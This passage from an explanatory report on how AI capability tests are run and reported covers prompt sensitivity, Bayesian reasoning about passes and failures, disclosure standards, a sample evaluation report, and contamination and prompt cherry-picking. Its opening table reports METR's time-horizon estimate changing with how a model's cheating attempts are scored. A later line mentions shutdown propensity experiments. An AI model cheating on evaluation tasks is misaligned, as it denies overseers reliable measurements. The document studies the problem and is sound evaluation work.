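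| Rule for cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three values came from the same model, prompts and runs, and only the scoring rule changed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which made the estimate extremely uncertain. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed the 11.3-hour figure as well.

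### What "can" and "cannot" claim

A claim about what a model can do is incomplete without the test conditions. For example, "Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3" and "Astra falls well short on ARC-AGI-3" both fit ARC Prize's results, and they seem to contradict each other only because they leave out the harness used.

Saying that a model can do a task means that it reliably succeeds under at least one prompt and set-up within a stated range, while saying that it can't means that it fails under all of them. One prompt that reliably works is therefore enough to show that the model can do the task, but a failure under one prompt rules out only that prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, similarly warns that a prompt that works badly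 for a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

Bayes' rule shows how much weaker a failure is as evidence. The odds that a model has an ability, after a test, are

odds after = odds before × P(result if able) / P(result if unable)

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability. The pass rates below are invented.

| Kind of item | Able model passes | Unable model passes | Chance of ability after a pass | Chance of inability after a failure |
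|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer, no hint | 60% | 5% | 92% | 70% |
| Two options, no hint | 80% | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Open answer, with a hint | 90% | 50% | 64% | 83% |

In the top row, a pass is much stronger evidence than a failure, because a capable model often fails when the prompt is unsuitable, while a model that lacks the ability rarely passes by luck. A pass loses this advantage when the question has only two options, as the car wash question does, because guessing works half the time. When the prompt includes a hint, a pass is weak evidence of ability, and a failure is more informative because the model failed even with help. A pass is therefore strong evidence of ability only if readers can check that the prompt didn't supply the answer. The rewritten vaccine question, for example, supplied it by naming typhoid fever.

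In the top row, failures under five independent prompts would raise the chance that the model lacks the ability from 70% to 99%. But five rewordings that all leave out the same fact aren't independent, so failures on all five may be little more informative than one.

### What to put in the report

Most published scores lack the details readers need to make these checks. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a generation or prompting setting. Some developers may have given the missing details elsewhere. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations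 had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

A report should start with all the exact text that reaches the model, including the system prompt, the worked examples in order and whatever the harness keeps between turns. A summary such as "MMLU with five examples" doesn't identify that text, because it fits all three of the programs from 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran the exam on various models with standardised prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction.

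Evaluators also need to report the model's version and settings, such as reasoning effort, temperature (the amount of randomness in word choice) and any tools. The International Network also lists the company that served the model, because providers can run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. It notes that replies vary even at a temperature of zero.

That variation is one reason to report the number of runs, along with a confidence interval. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better. Repeating the same 100 questions can't remove this uncertainty, because it concerns how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. In AI 800-3,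 the US standards institute NIST distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on similar questions.

To check the scoring, readers need the marking code and either the gold answers or an explanation of how the evaluators produced them. If a judge model marked the answers, readers also need its version, its prompt and any notes it received, since faulty notes led GPT-5.4 to mark correct answers as wrong on CORE-100. Evaluators should also make the tested model's replies available so that other people can mark them again.

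Evaluators should then list every prompt revision in order, with the reason for it and the results before and after. The reason helps readers judge whether a change repaired an omission or told the model something it was supposed to infer. Both sets of results should come from the same test items, or a change in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of the wording. The list should include revisions that the evaluators tried and dropped, because readers can't otherwise tell how long they searched for a good result.

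The report should disclose the evaluators' interests. For example, METR states that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to review and approve its post.

### A sample report

This invented report covers a test of 60 paired scenarios similar to Ravi's errands.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model allow for an unstated physical constraint when it chooses between two errands? |
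| Items | 60 pairs. The constraint applies in one half of each pair, and a change of one fact removes it in the other. Random split before the first run: 20 pairs for tuning, 40 for the final test |
| Model | Model X, version of 3 August 2026, from its developer's own service; medium reasoning effort; temperature 1; no tools |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Final instructions | "Read the situation. Which errand should the person do first? Name that errand only." |
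| Runs | Five per item, each in a new conversation |
| Scoring rule | Software reads which errand the reply puts first. Two people checked 100 replies and agreed with the software on 99 |
| Human check | Ten adults answered each item without seeing the gold answer. At least eight chose it every time |
| Interests | No payment from the developer and no review by it before publication |
| Withheld | The text of the 40 final pairs |

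The evaluators made their revisions on the 20 tuning pairs, which gave 100 replies for each half:

| Version | Change and reason | Correct, constraint applies | Correct, constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions: "Which errand is it more efficient to do first?" | 52 | 81 |
| 2 | New scoring rule, same replies. The old rule rejected any reply that named both errands, even in the right order | 61 | 84 |
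| 3 | "Should the person do first" replaces "is it more efficient to do first". Some readers in a pilot took "efficient" to mean the quicker errand | 68 | 85 |
| 4 (not adopted) | States the constraint, for example that the ice cream will melt. For diagnosis only, because it gives away the intended inference | 95 | Not run |

On the 40 final pairs, 67% of replies were correct with version 3 when the constraint applied (95% interval 56% to 78%), and 84% were correct when it didn't (76% to 92%). With version 1's wording, graded under the new rule, the figures were 63% and 83%. The evaluators calculated the intervals across the 40 scenarios because five replies to the same scenario aren't independent tests.

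The report concludes that, with these prompts and settings, Model X usually chose the right errand but often missed unstated constraints. It met most of these constraints once the prompt stated them. The test doesn't show how the model would do with more reasoning or with tools.

The table shows that nine of the 16 points gained in the tuning results, from 52 to 68, came from the marking. Readers given only those results might have credited the whole rise to clearer wording. On the final pairs, the new wording gained four points, too few to count as a clear improvement with intervals this wide.

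### What existing guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until the end of March. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft asks evaluators to document what they want to measure and how they will use the results. It treats operating procedures as a factor in the score, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and warns against claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope.

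The International Network's guidance builds on that draft and is more specific about prompts. It tells evaluators to save prompt templates and full logs, and to record what they revised in each round, why, and how the results changed. This record is nearly the same as the list of revisions in the sample report. But the guidance is written for evaluators using an existing test and doesn't cover how to build one. Someone who rewrites questions or corrects gold answers, as the makers of several benchmarks have done, needs to record those changes in the same way. The guidance also leaves out propensity tests, such as the shutdown experiments, where changing the instructions can alter the result just as much.

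Under ISED's standard, evaluators should report enough for other people to repeat the test or work out how it relates to their own use. This includes the system and user prompts, and the prompt and version of any judge model.

OLMES, a standard that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, goes further than disclosure by fixing the prompt format, the worked examples and the method for determining a model's answer on a group of multiple-choice benchmarks. Laboratories that follow it can compare their scores directly, which would have prevented the confusion over LLaMA. But Sclar and colleagues found that a fixed format can still suit one model better than another.

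Whether evaluators should use the same prompt for every model depends on their aim. The International Network recommends identical scoring in every comparison but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to measure the most each model can do. In that case, evaluators should also report how much effort they put into each model's prompt, since a model for which they tried 50 prompts has an advantage over one for which they tried two.

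### Contamination, hazardous items and hand-picked prompts

Publishing all the questions can damage a test, because they can end up in later models' training data. Evaluators can still safely publish much of the set-up, including the system prompt, instructions, answer format and scoring code, because these reveal little about the answers. They can also include a few sample items to show readers what the rest are like.

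ISED recommends keeping part of the question set private. A model that does much better on the public part than on an equally difficult private part has probably seen the public questions. The private part has to be large, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the questions to that developer, so evaluators need an agreement about how it stores and uses them, or new questions from time to time.

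Evaluators can use hashes to prove that they haven't changed private questions. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash. Evaluators can publish the hashes before testing and release the questions years later, when anyone can recalculate the hashes and compare them. They should add a random string to each question before hashing it, or someone could guess a short question and confirm the guess by checking its hash. A hash doesn't show that a question was clear or that its gold answer was right, so an independent reviewer still has to read the private questions.

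Some test items, such as detailed questions about making weapons, are too dangerous to ever release. For these, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators built and checked the set, publishing harmless imitations, and sharing the real items only with vetted people who need them. Readers then have to trust those people to spot an ambiguous question or a prompt that gives away the answer. That is a real loss, and the danger that justifies it doesn't apply to the prompts of an ordinary reasoning test.

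Choosing a prompt after seeing the results tends to inflate the reported score, because the best of several scores is partly luck. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator tries each on a different random set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the evaluator can expect to report 77% for a prompt that is no better than the others. Using the same 100 questions for every prompt usually reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

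Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes this bias. The International Network advises setting aside two to five items for informal trials, 70% to 80% of the set for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls mixing these up one of the most common and serious mistakes. The proportions work badly for small tests. If only 25 of 100 questions remain for the final score, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 18 points. The Network accepts that the number of items matters more than the percentages, and for that reason the final test in the sample report used two thirds of the pairs.

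Evaluators can further limit their own freedom by preregistering the prompts, the scoring rule and the planned comparisons, as Li and colleagues did with their comparisons on CORE-100. Preregistration can still allow corrections, which answers the usual objection that nobody can foresee every fault. A plan that forbade changes would have forced the CORE-Bench team to keep rejecting "96.12" as a wrong answer. Evaluators who find a fault can fix it, record when and why they did so, and publish the score under the original plan beside the corrected one.

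Picking the best result does little harm when readers can see the others. The 99.9% for Astra was the highest of six scores with the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize published all six. The lowest was 96.7%, so the choice of setting added at most about three points. The 62.7% was also the highest of six scores, but the lowest with the Standard harness was 17.5%. A reader who plans to run the model at low effort should expect a score closer to 17.5%.
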